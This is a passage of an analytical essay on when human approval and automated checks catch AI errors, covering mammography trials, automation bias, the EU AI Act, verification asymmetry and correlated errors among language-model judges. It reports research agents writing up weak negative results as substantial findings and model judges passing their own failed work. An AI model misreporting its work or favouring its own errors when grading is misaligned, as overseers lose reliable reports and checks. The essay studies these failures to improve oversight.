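The largest of these trials is MASAI, in which Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women in a breast screening program to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. MASAI therefore combined sorting with a form of approval, but at least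 one person still looked at every examination.

With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and the reading workload fell by 44 percent. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 participants, 1.5 percent of women in each group had a false positive, so the radiologists did not seem to find more cancers simply by flagging more women.

These results did not settle whether the single reader was missing more cancers. If the reader relaxed after seeing a low score, some cancers might have gone unnoticed until a woman developed symptoms. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support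 and 1.76 without.

The interval cancer rate was about 12 percent lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial showed, as it aimed to, that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, but it did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups.

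Researchers disagree about what the extra detected cancers mean. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of benefit. Sánchez is more cautious because the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. His caution seems right, since a small invasive cancer might not have become dangerous, and only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

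MASAI also had no group in which the AI decided alone. It compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and Vaccaro and her colleagues also found that people with AI did better on average than people without it. The results therefore support giving radiologists AI, but they cannot show how much the radiologists improved on the AI alone.

### How an approver becomes nominal

In all these trials, the system's advice was good on the whole, but a builder also needs to know what people do when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence should make a person doubt it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this bias in 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed training in using AI. All of them diagnosed six written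 cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

The physicians who received sound advice scored about 85 percent, and those whose advice contained errors scored about 73 percent. All of them had learned that such models make mistakes, but many still followed the bad advice. The experiment had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of sound advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Even so, a hospital should not expect a training course to solve the problem. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which people read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

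Approvers in ordinary work have even less reason to be suspicious. If a system is wrong in 5 percent of cases, an approver who checks every answer carefully will find nothing wrong in 19 out of 20. If the error rate falls to 0.5 percent, the approver will find nothing wrong in 199 out of 200. Improving the system can therefore weaken the human check on it, because careful reading starts to feel like a waste of time, especially if the employer counts completed cases or requires an explanation for each rejected answer.

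Suppose an approver catches 90 percent of the errors in the answers they examine closely, but examines only half of the answers this way and approves the rest. In the formula, d, the share of errors caught, is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. With the earlier figures, the cost of checking a thousand cases falls from 5,000 to 2,500, a saving that a manager will notice and may welcome. But the average number of uncaught errors rises from 5 to 27.5, adding 45,000 in losses that may take months to appear. V drops from 23.65 to about −18.18 per case. V turns negative once the approver closely examines less than about 72 percent of the answers, even though the organization can still describe the system as an assistant with a person in charge.

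The approver may also be unable to see that the system performs badly overall. Sánchez discusses a model that hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested how well it distinguished patients with sepsis from those without, it scored 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not revealed the problem. Clinicians see patients one at a time, so a false alarm or a missed case looks like an isolated mistake until somebody counts the errors.

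People who approve a system's output can also become worse at the task itself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that had introduced detection software. In colonoscopies done without the software, the share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 28.4 percent of 795 before it was introduced to 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards.

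The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have been busier. The study compared periods of only three months each, which is a short time for endoscopists who had done thousands of procedures to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks. Either explanation is a problem for a hospital that expects its staff to notice what the software misses. It is also a problem when a system sorts cases, because people who see only the cases it selects get little practice with the rest.

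A builder can test whether an approver is still really checking the system's answers by adding known wrong answers to the queue and counting how many the approver rejects. This takes little effort and gives a direct estimate of d. A high approval rate alone could mean either that the system is excellent or that the approver is inattentive.

### When the system decides

Sometimes the approver is not worth the money. With the earlier amounts, a system that decides alone is worth 40 − 2,000e per case. With an approver who costs 5 per case and catches 90 percent of errors, it is worth 35 − 227e. The two are equal when e is about 0.28 percent, or about one error in 350 cases. Below that rate, the approver costs more than they save. If the approver catches only half the errors, the break-even rate rises to about one error in 200 cases. It is higher still if the approver also overrules correct answers,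 as people seem to do when the AI is better than they are.

These calculations assume that an uncaught error does the same harm whoever decides. In screening for diabetic eye disease, a system can decide by itself with a much higher error rate because the arrangements around it reduce the harm. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and early treatment can prevent much of the resulting blindness. The system analyzes photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist reading them. Patients with a positive result are referred to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result return for another screening, usually in a year.

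In the pivotal trial, the main test for approval by American regulators, the system examined 900 people with diabetes. According to Sánchez, it detected 87.2 percent of those who had the disease and cleared 90.7 percent of those who did not, which met the targets set in advance. If 200 of every 1,000 people screened had the disease, the system would refer 174 of them and miss 26. It would also refer 74 people without the disease and clear the other 726.

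The specialist examines all 248 people with a positive result, so for them the system only sorts cases, and a false alarm usually means an unnecessary appointment. Nobody checks the 752 negative results, 26 of which are wrong. The system decides by itself only for these 752 people, and the case for letting it do so depends on what happens to the 26 who get a wrong result.

The use meets several of the other criteria. The disease usually develops slowly, so the next screening may catch what this one missed, although a patient whose disease is already advanced has less time. A specialist can independently check a positive result by examining the eye. One patient's result does not change another's, but a fault in the software could affect every clinic using it. The system also answers one narrow question from one kind of image, which makes it easier to test than a program for all of internal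 medicine.

A fair comparison also has to include what patients would get otherwise. If a clinic has no specialist to read the photographs, requiring one may mean that some patients have no examination at all. For those patients, a system that misses 13 percent of cases is much better than nothing. But this argument depends on specialists being available for the patients with positive results, because detecting the disease does them little good without treatment.

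### Assistance in the EU AI Act

The distinction between assisting and deciding also has legal consequences in the European Union. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places special duties on high-risk systems, including those for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exemption is available if the system's intended purpose meets any one of four conditions:

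- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the wording of a finished document.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. For example, it might show that a teacher's grades differ from their usual pattern.
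- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or behavior. A program that ranks job applicants will normally do this, so the employer cannot avoid the rules by having a recruiter approve the ranking.

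The second and third conditions resemble the criticism design, since a person does the work before the system contributes. The list does not include approval, which is sensible given the evidence on automation bias, because the system may have materially influenced an outcome even if a person approved it. The American rule on clinical decision support puts more weight on whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation.

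The exemption still has a weakness, because its four conditions concern what the provider intends the system to do. The provider makes the initial judgment that a system qualifies, and has to document it before putting the system on the market. But an employer might buy a tool to summarize files and then stop reading the files, so that the summaries effectively determine the decisions. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. That duty does not cover an exempt system, even though its users may come to rely on it just as heavily.

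The exemption also does not apply to most of the medical systems in the trials above. Medical devices generally fall into the high-risk class under a separate part of the Act that covers regulated products, whether or not a doctor makes the final decision. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for Annex III uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but now apply from December 2, 2027. Those for AI in regulated products now apply from August 2, 2028.

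## When is an answer easier to check than to produce?

Endoscopists can check the marks from detection software much faster than physicians can check a diagnosis from GPT-4. Builders who can choose should prefer problems like the endoscopists', where an answer takes much less work to check than to produce.

### A small puzzle

Finding some of the numbers 14, 23, 37, 41, 58, 66, 79 and 85 that add up to exactly 200 may take a few minutes, because there are 256 possible selections. Checking that 14 + 41 + 66 + 79 = 200 takes a few seconds. Each extra number doubles the possible selections, so forty numbers allow about a trillion, but checking a proposed selection takes at most 39 additions.

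Computer scientists place this puzzle in a class of problems called NP. Roughly, a yes-or-no question belongs to NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is a solution that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here the question is whether any selection adds up to 200, and any selection with that total proves that the answer is yes. Some methods are faster than trying every selection, but nobody knows one that is quick for all such puzzles.

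Only a "yes" is easy to check in this way. If a program reports that no selection adds up to 200, there may be no short piece of evidence to check, and the user has to trust the search or repeat it. Screening has a similar problem. A radiologist can examine a mark on an image more quickly than they can confirm that an unmarked image contains no cancer.

The puzzle also defines exactly what counts as a right answer, which most practical tasks do not. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits most people would take years.

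One of Wei's examples of easy checking is less convincing. He writes that a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, while any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but can't see whether the site is leaking passwords. Keles, a blogger who writes about verification, doubts that two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system. For most practical tasks, somebody has to decide what to check, and they may leave out something important.

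### How DENDRAL used the asymmetry

DENDRAL, one of the earliest expert systems, relied on this difference between producing and checking. Its builders began work in 1965 and wanted it to find the structures of molecules. Chemists often know which atoms a molecule contains but not how they are joined, and the same atoms can form many structures with different properties.

A mass spectrometer provides evidence about the structure. It bombards a sample with electrons, which break the molecules into fragments, and sorts the charged fragments by mass. The resulting spectrum records each mass and how common it was. As Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, explain, chemists can use theory to predict the fragments from a known structure, but they cannot run the calculation backwards to get the structure from the fragments. DENDRAL therefore proposed structures and ran the calculation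 forwards:

1. **Plan.** Rules obtained from a specialist link features of the spectrum to pieces of a molecule. The program uses them to list pieces that the structure must or must not contain.
2. **Generate.** A generator produces every structure that fits the formula and these constraints, each exactly once.
3. **Predict.** A program called PREDICTOR applies rules about which bonds break, and works out the spectrum each structure should give.
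4. **Compare.** The program compares the predictions with the laboratory's spectrum and ranks the closest matches highest.

Lindsay and colleagues reproduce a session with the generator in which a chemist supplied constraints for a compound with the formula C₁₂H₁₄O. The chemist knew, among other things, that it had a carbon-oxygen group in a ring of five atoms and no methyl groups. The program first treated some known pieces as single blocks and found 18 ways to join them. Filling in the atoms of one kind of block gave 29 structures, and filling in the rest gave 47. The chemist could then add constraints or, if the list was short enough, choose from it by judgment.

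Buchanan (1981) noted in *Research on Expert Systems* that the generator returned all the structures that fitted the facts, even if the facts could not single one out. But nobody could tell by inspecting the 47 structures whether a 48th was missing. To check that the list was complete, the builders relied on a mathematical proof that their method missed no structures, and they compared the program's totals with independent counts. Most expert systems had no such guarantee. Gevarter (1982) warned in *An Overview of Expert Systems* that a search guided by rules of thumb could fail even when a solution was within reach.

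DENDRAL's test was also only as good as the theory behind it. The first version assumed that every bond that could break would break, one at a time. This was nearly right for amino acids but not for other kinds of compound. A mass spectrum also reveals little about a molecule's three-dimensional shape, so two molecules that differ only in shape would both pass the test. The builders later added programs that used other evidence, such as how a compound reacts with other chemicals.

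### How reliable are the answers that pass?

Suppose a share p of a system's answers is right, and the check passes all of these. It also passes a share f of the wrong answers. This is the false acceptance rate, or 1 − d in the earlier formula. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose a system produces a thousand answers, and a check passes every right answer and one wrong answer in a hundred (f = 0.01). If 20 percent of the answers are right (p = 0.2), the check passes 200 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so about 96 percent of the accepted answers are right. If only 2 percent are right (p = 0.02), it passes 20 right answers and about 10 wrong ones, so only about 67 percent of the accepted answers are right. A check that is good enough for the better system is therefore not good enough for the worse one, which would need a check that passes only about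 one wrong answer in 1,200 to reach 96 percent.

A builder who has measured f therefore still needs to know p for the cases the system will get. Users who are pleased with a system may start giving it harder problems, which lowers p. The accepted answers then become less reliable, even if the check catches the same share of errors as before. Checking also takes more work, since a person has to check an average of five answers for each right one when p = 0.2, and fifty when p = 0.02.

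Real checks also reject some right answers. *Trusting the Verifier*, slides from TPTP, a project that collects test problems for theorem-proving programs, calls a verifier complete if it finds every fault and sound if it finds only faults. The slides treat completeness as more important, and the arithmetic supports this. With p = 0.2 and f = 0.01, if a check wrongly rejects half of the right answers, about 93 percent of the answers it accepts are still right. If it instead accepts all the right answers and half of the wrong ones, only a third of the answers it accepts are right.

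### When checking costs less than doing the work

Let W be the cost of doing a case oneself, g the cost of running the system and c the cost of the check. If the check makes no mistakes and a person redoes every case it rejects, the average cost per case is g + c + (1 − p)·W. This is less than W when

c + g < p·W

The condition is the same if the system keeps trying until an answer passes, as long as each attempt has the same chance of being right. Suppose the work takes an hour without the system, and running the system costs almost nothing. A six-minute check is then worthwhile if more than 10 percent of the answers are right, and a 45-minute check if more than 75 percent are. In practice, a builder should require a higher percentage, because some wrong answers will pass the check and cause losses.

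A builder can also reduce c by preparing the check in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a programming exercise. If tests take forty hours to write and cut the time to check each answer from thirty minutes to two, they save time overall after 86 answers. This favors the routine tasks that Bobrow and colleagues preferred, since a builder can seldom reuse a check written for a single unusual case.

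### Four kinds of check

The table ranks four common kinds of check, with the strongest at the top.

| Check | What passing it establishes | How a wrong answer can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | The statement does not match what people meant |
| Physical measurement | The answer agrees with what happened | The measurement cannot tell it from a wrong alternative |
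| Test suite | The program gives the expected results in the chosen cases | The program fails in a case that nobody chose |
| Expert reading | A knowledgeable person found no serious error | The reader misses the error or has a different standard |

A formal proof checker is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a precise language. Lean is a widely used example, and OpenAI used it for the mathematical results described below. According to the TPTP slides, people have more reason to trust a weak checker, one that approves only small steps. A small, simple checker is less likely to contain an unnoticed mistake, and it can be simple because it does not have to find the proof itself.

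Measurements can also settle questions without anyone's opinion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an automated search for faster ways to train a small language model. Its scoring used both training speed and the trained model's quality. A clock can show that one training method took less time than another, though the difference may come from chance variation between runs.

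Programmers commonly check code with test suites. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also on Kirgis and colleagues' list, creates modified versions of a coding agent and chooses which to keep by their scores on sets of programming problems. Tests are likely to miss rare failures. If a program fails on a share s of possible inputs, it passes n randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. A program that fails on one input in a hundred passes a hundred such tests about 37 percent of the time, and one that fails on one input in ten thousand passes them about 99 percent of the time. Good testers do better by choosing difficult cases, but they have to think of those cases first.

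Expert reading is often the only way to check an answer. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems. The problems required complete arguments instead of short answers, and OpenAI acknowledged that the attempts were hard to verify without expert review.

Experts also disagree. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Some of this disagreement was about importance rather than correctness, and none of the stronger checks can assess importance. The ranking holds only in general, since a careful specialist may find more errors than a poor test suite.

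### Mathematical results with and without formal proofs

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions or substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. According to OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare manuscripts, and the model then wrote each argument as a formal proof in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the published proofs contained no uses of "sorry", which Lean users write in place of an unproved step.

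According to the same account, finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's prices, although Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, understood this as the price of each solution. Either way, having specialists check every step of the 249-page manuscript could easily cost more than producing the solutions.

Willison also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. Outsiders therefore do not know p, because they cannot tell how often the model produces a wrong argument. With a formal proof, f is close to zero, so the formula gives a result close to 1 whatever p is. But p matters a great deal if people have to read the arguments. Suppose readers miss one wrong argument in ten. If half of the model's arguments are right, about 91 percent of those that pass are right, but if only one in twenty is right, the figure falls to about 34 percent.

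Checking the First Proof attempts that OpenAI published in February 2026 requires expert readers of this kind and a lot of their time. If a specialist needed two days for each argument, a hundred arguments would take 200 working days.

Lean confirms only that a proof establishes its formal statement, so a person must still check that the statement matches the intended claim. For example, Lean's whole numbers start at zero and its subtraction on them stops there, so 0 − 1 equals 0. Lean will accept a proof that some whole number stays the same when one is subtracted from it, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A mathematician would notice this in a single line, but might miss a similar mismatch in pages of definitions. Smith made the same objection to proofs about programs in 1985. A formal proof still usually leaves much less to check, because a specialist has to read the statement and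 its definitions rather than the entire proof.

### Does AI learn best what people can check?

Wei also uses the asymmetry to predict which tasks AI will learn. Under his "verifier's law," the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

His reasoning depends on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system makes many attempts, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored well. A cheap automatic check can provide those scores. Wei lists five conditions for such a check:

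- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The score closely follows the solution's real quality.
- The score can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

One of his examples is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size.

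Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks of the past decade were easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also observes that hard-to-verify benchmarks seldom become popular, so there are few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The surveys of expert systems had a similar gap, because they lacked projects that nobody had chosen to build. Kirgis and colleagues offer better support. They cite several cases in which AI agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, but in their own tests, agents failed at open-ended research.

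The relationship is unlikely to be strictly proportional, though. If the number puzzle had a thousand very large numbers, a computer could still check a selection instantly, but almost every attempt would fail, and a total that was wrong by one would give little idea of which numbers to change, leaving almost nothing to reward in training. Wei's condition about ranking solutions partly covers this, but only by making "verifiable" mean more than easy to check. His prediction is also hard to refute, since he could say that any unsolved task was impossible to solve.

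Kim's *Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes tasks whose answers can be checked when the system is in use from tasks whose answers can be checked only in training. Writing a program that comes with its own tests is an example of the first kind. Competition mathematics is an example of the second, because developers have the answers to the training problems but a user with a new problem does not have its answer. This matters when choosing an application because training may make the system more accurate at both kinds of task, but only the first kind gives the user an easy way to find the remaining errors.

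### What happens when people have to review everything

Programmers can run tests on code, and they already review one another's work. Even so, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers at one software company could not keep up. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes that are accepted into a program) per engineer within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

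The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were contributing, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
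| A review with a person's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Because the total volume had also tripled, the number of changes that no person reviewed must have grown far more than the percentages did, perhaps ninefold.

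The condition c + g < p·W applies to one answer at a time, so it does not account for this problem. Checking a change may take much less time than writing it, but when AI makes changes easier to write, people produce more of them. The total time needed for checking then grows faster than the number of people who can do it.

He and colleagues did not find a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the old reviews may have been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers may have replaced them well. Or the damage may not yet have shown up in these measures, which can miss security holes, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company was unusually favorable to AI and did not limit employees' use of the tools, so its experience may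 not be typical.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute among developers over human code review. Some want people to remain accountable for reviewing every change, while others see human review as the bottleneck. One company, StrongDM, has instructed its AI agents that people must not review the code. This is defensible only if the automatic checks are strong enough given the harm an uncaught error could do. A company that keeps human review needs to plan reviewers' time as carefully as programmers' time, and to decide in advance which changes can skip review.

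### Research without a cheap check

Kirgis and colleagues studied work that is much harder to check than code. They gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work on the conference's scale from 1 to 6.

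The agents' papers received scores of 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, and the original authors judged the agents' opening hypotheses similar to their own. But the agents dropped promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and wrote up the weak negative results as if they were substantial findings. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software produced similar failures.

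The agents could get some check on their work by asking AI reviewers to read their drafts. Across fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research. It is also unclear how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

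Two papers are a small sample, and graders who knew that an AI had written the work may have judged it more harshly. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better. But grading will still take a lot of expert time. Each review took days, which is why the study covered only two papers.

By the earlier condition, if a study takes sixty working days and a review takes three, delegating it would save time once more than 5 percent of the agents' papers were right, leaving aside the cost of running the agents. But the graders could judge the work in days because they had already spent months on the same questions. Someone who had delegated the question from the start would lack that knowledge and might need weeks to judge the work as reliably.

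### What the criterion leaves out

Restricting AI to easily checked answers would exclude much of the work people most want help with. Kirgis and colleagues mention choosing which hypotheses to pursue, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognizing when to abandon an approach. Many decisions in medicine and management are also hard to check, because a good decision can turn out badly and people may disagree about what they wanted from it.

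People who apply this criterion may also be tempted to replace their real goal with one they can test. The company that He and colleagues studied wanted more productive engineers, but it measured merged pull requests. Developers do not seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request nearly doubled in size. But the count did not measure how useful the new code was or how much less of it people were reviewing. A system trained or selected on such a measure may also learn to raise its score without advancing the goal.

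A builder can sometimes avoid both problems by dividing the task between the AI and people. DENDRAL generated structures and compared them with a measurement, while the chemist decided which compound was worth studying and which of the structures that matched was most plausible. A hospital could use AI to find studies relevant to a patient's treatment, since a doctor can confirm that each study exists and supports the claim it is cited for. The doctor and patient would still have to decide whether the likely benefit was worth the side effects.

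## What makes a check independent of the system it checks?

A doctor can check that a study cited by an AI system exists by looking it up in a library catalog, which the AI did not write. Asking the same AI would be faster, but a system that has invented a study may well confirm that it exists. Both checks might do well in a general test and still differ greatly in how often they miss this system's errors.

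A check is independent of a system if it misses that system's errors no more often than it misses errors in general. Suppose a system is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and a check misses 10 percent of errors overall. If the check is independent, 5% × 10% = 0.5 percent of all answers are wrong and uncaught. If it misses 60 percent of this system's errors, 3 percent of all answers are wrong and uncaught. With the amounts used in the first section, this increase lowers the system's value from 23.65 to −25.60 per case.

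A builder needs to know how often a check misses this system's errors. Independence matters because it lets the builder rely on a miss rate measured elsewhere. Adding known wrong answers to an approver's queue, as suggested earlier, is therefore a good test only if they are about as hard to catch as the system's own errors. If the planted errors are misspelled names and impossible dates, and the system's own errors are plausible but false diagnoses, the test will make the approver look far better at catching errors than they are.

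### Shared difficulty

Two people who have never met can make the same mistake because the same part of a problem is hard for both. Suppose a tenth of all cases are hard, and a system gets half of those wrong and none of the others. A second system, built separately as a check, has the same error rates on hard and easy cases. Each is wrong in 5 percent of all cases, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.25 percent. But all their errors fall among the hard cases, so even if chance decides which of those each gets wrong, both are wrong in 2.5 percent of all cases, ten times as many.

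Some engineers in the 1970s and 1980s hoped to avoid this problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer uses the output that most versions agree on. The idea came from hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that duplicate hardware can greatly improve reliability because parts wear out independently, but that this does not mean design mistakes are independent too.

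*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it. The program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

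Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right in more than 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Students from both universities wrote programs with the shared faults. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the programs used. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble.

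Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students were the main supporters of N-version programming to object. The critics said that the students in the experiment had worked too casually and on too small a problem. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiment had found few identical ones. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs that rejected independence too, and one of the critics was among its researchers. The reply gives only one side of the dispute, but student carelessness can't easily explain the NASA result.

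Voting still helped. According to the reply, the average program failed in about 700 of the million cases, and the average group of three failed in about 40. Based on the published failure counts, the average group would have failed only about once if the failures had been independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents and obtained 48 acceptable programs, written by various models in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was geometric. The programs had to determine whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. Changing the language often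 made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Combining these programs in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and his colleagues take as strong evidence for the method. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the 387, and two better programs could easily outvote it. The worst groups still failed in 419 cases, because voting can't correct a mistake when at least two of the three programs fail on the same case.

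### Shared origin

Language models often have more in common than two students do, since developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed. A builder therefore cannot always tell from the suppliers' names whether two models are related.

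Random choice is a low standard, though, because people would probably also agree more than a third of the time. Test writers try to make some wrong options tempting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Typical values among human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research on different questions, but the gap is large.

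Asking more models may therefore add little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

Builders also use models to grade answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that bias toward a model's own work is difficult to measure, because a model that really is better than its rivals is right to prefer its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided this problem by using requirements that a program can check, such as whether code passes a particular test, and looking only at those an answer had failed. On one set of programming problems, GPT-5 was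 about twenty times as likely to pass failed work of its own as failed work from an unrelated model.

That was by far the highest of the twelve ratios, most of which were between 1 and 2. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on those problems, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, so even twenty times its usual rate may mean few bad passes. But a builder who chose it for its overall accuracy would have badly overestimated how well it caught its own mistakes.

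A judge can also pass wrong answers because it is lenient in general. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separated leniency from shared blind spots by having six models judge the same wrong answers to questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors, even after the study adjusted for each judge's general leniency. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar pattern when eight models ranked one another's medical answers. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

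In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of tasks. They found that a checker from a different model family generally improved the results most, while models gained very little from checking their own answers. They suggest this may be because recent models already check their work while producing it. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of the outputs from one family, Qwen3. If this explanation is right, the remaining errors are mostly ones that the model cannot recognize, so a second look by the same model finds few of them.

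### Shared information

A reviewer who works from a system's summary can notice a claim that looks wrong, but cannot see what the system left out. Suppose a program condenses a long patient file and omits an allergy to penicillin. A doctor who reads only the summary has no reason to question a penicillin prescription. If 30 percent of the system's errors are omissions like this, and the reviewer catches 90 percent of the rest, only 63 percent of all errors are caught. That is below the threshold of about 66 percent under which the system in the first section's example lost money.

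A system's explanation of its own answer has the same limitation. It may show that the conclusion follows from the facts it mentions, but the reviewer also needs to know whether facts it leaves out count against the conclusion. The Dipmeter Advisor's users could check for such facts because they had the original readings on the screen.

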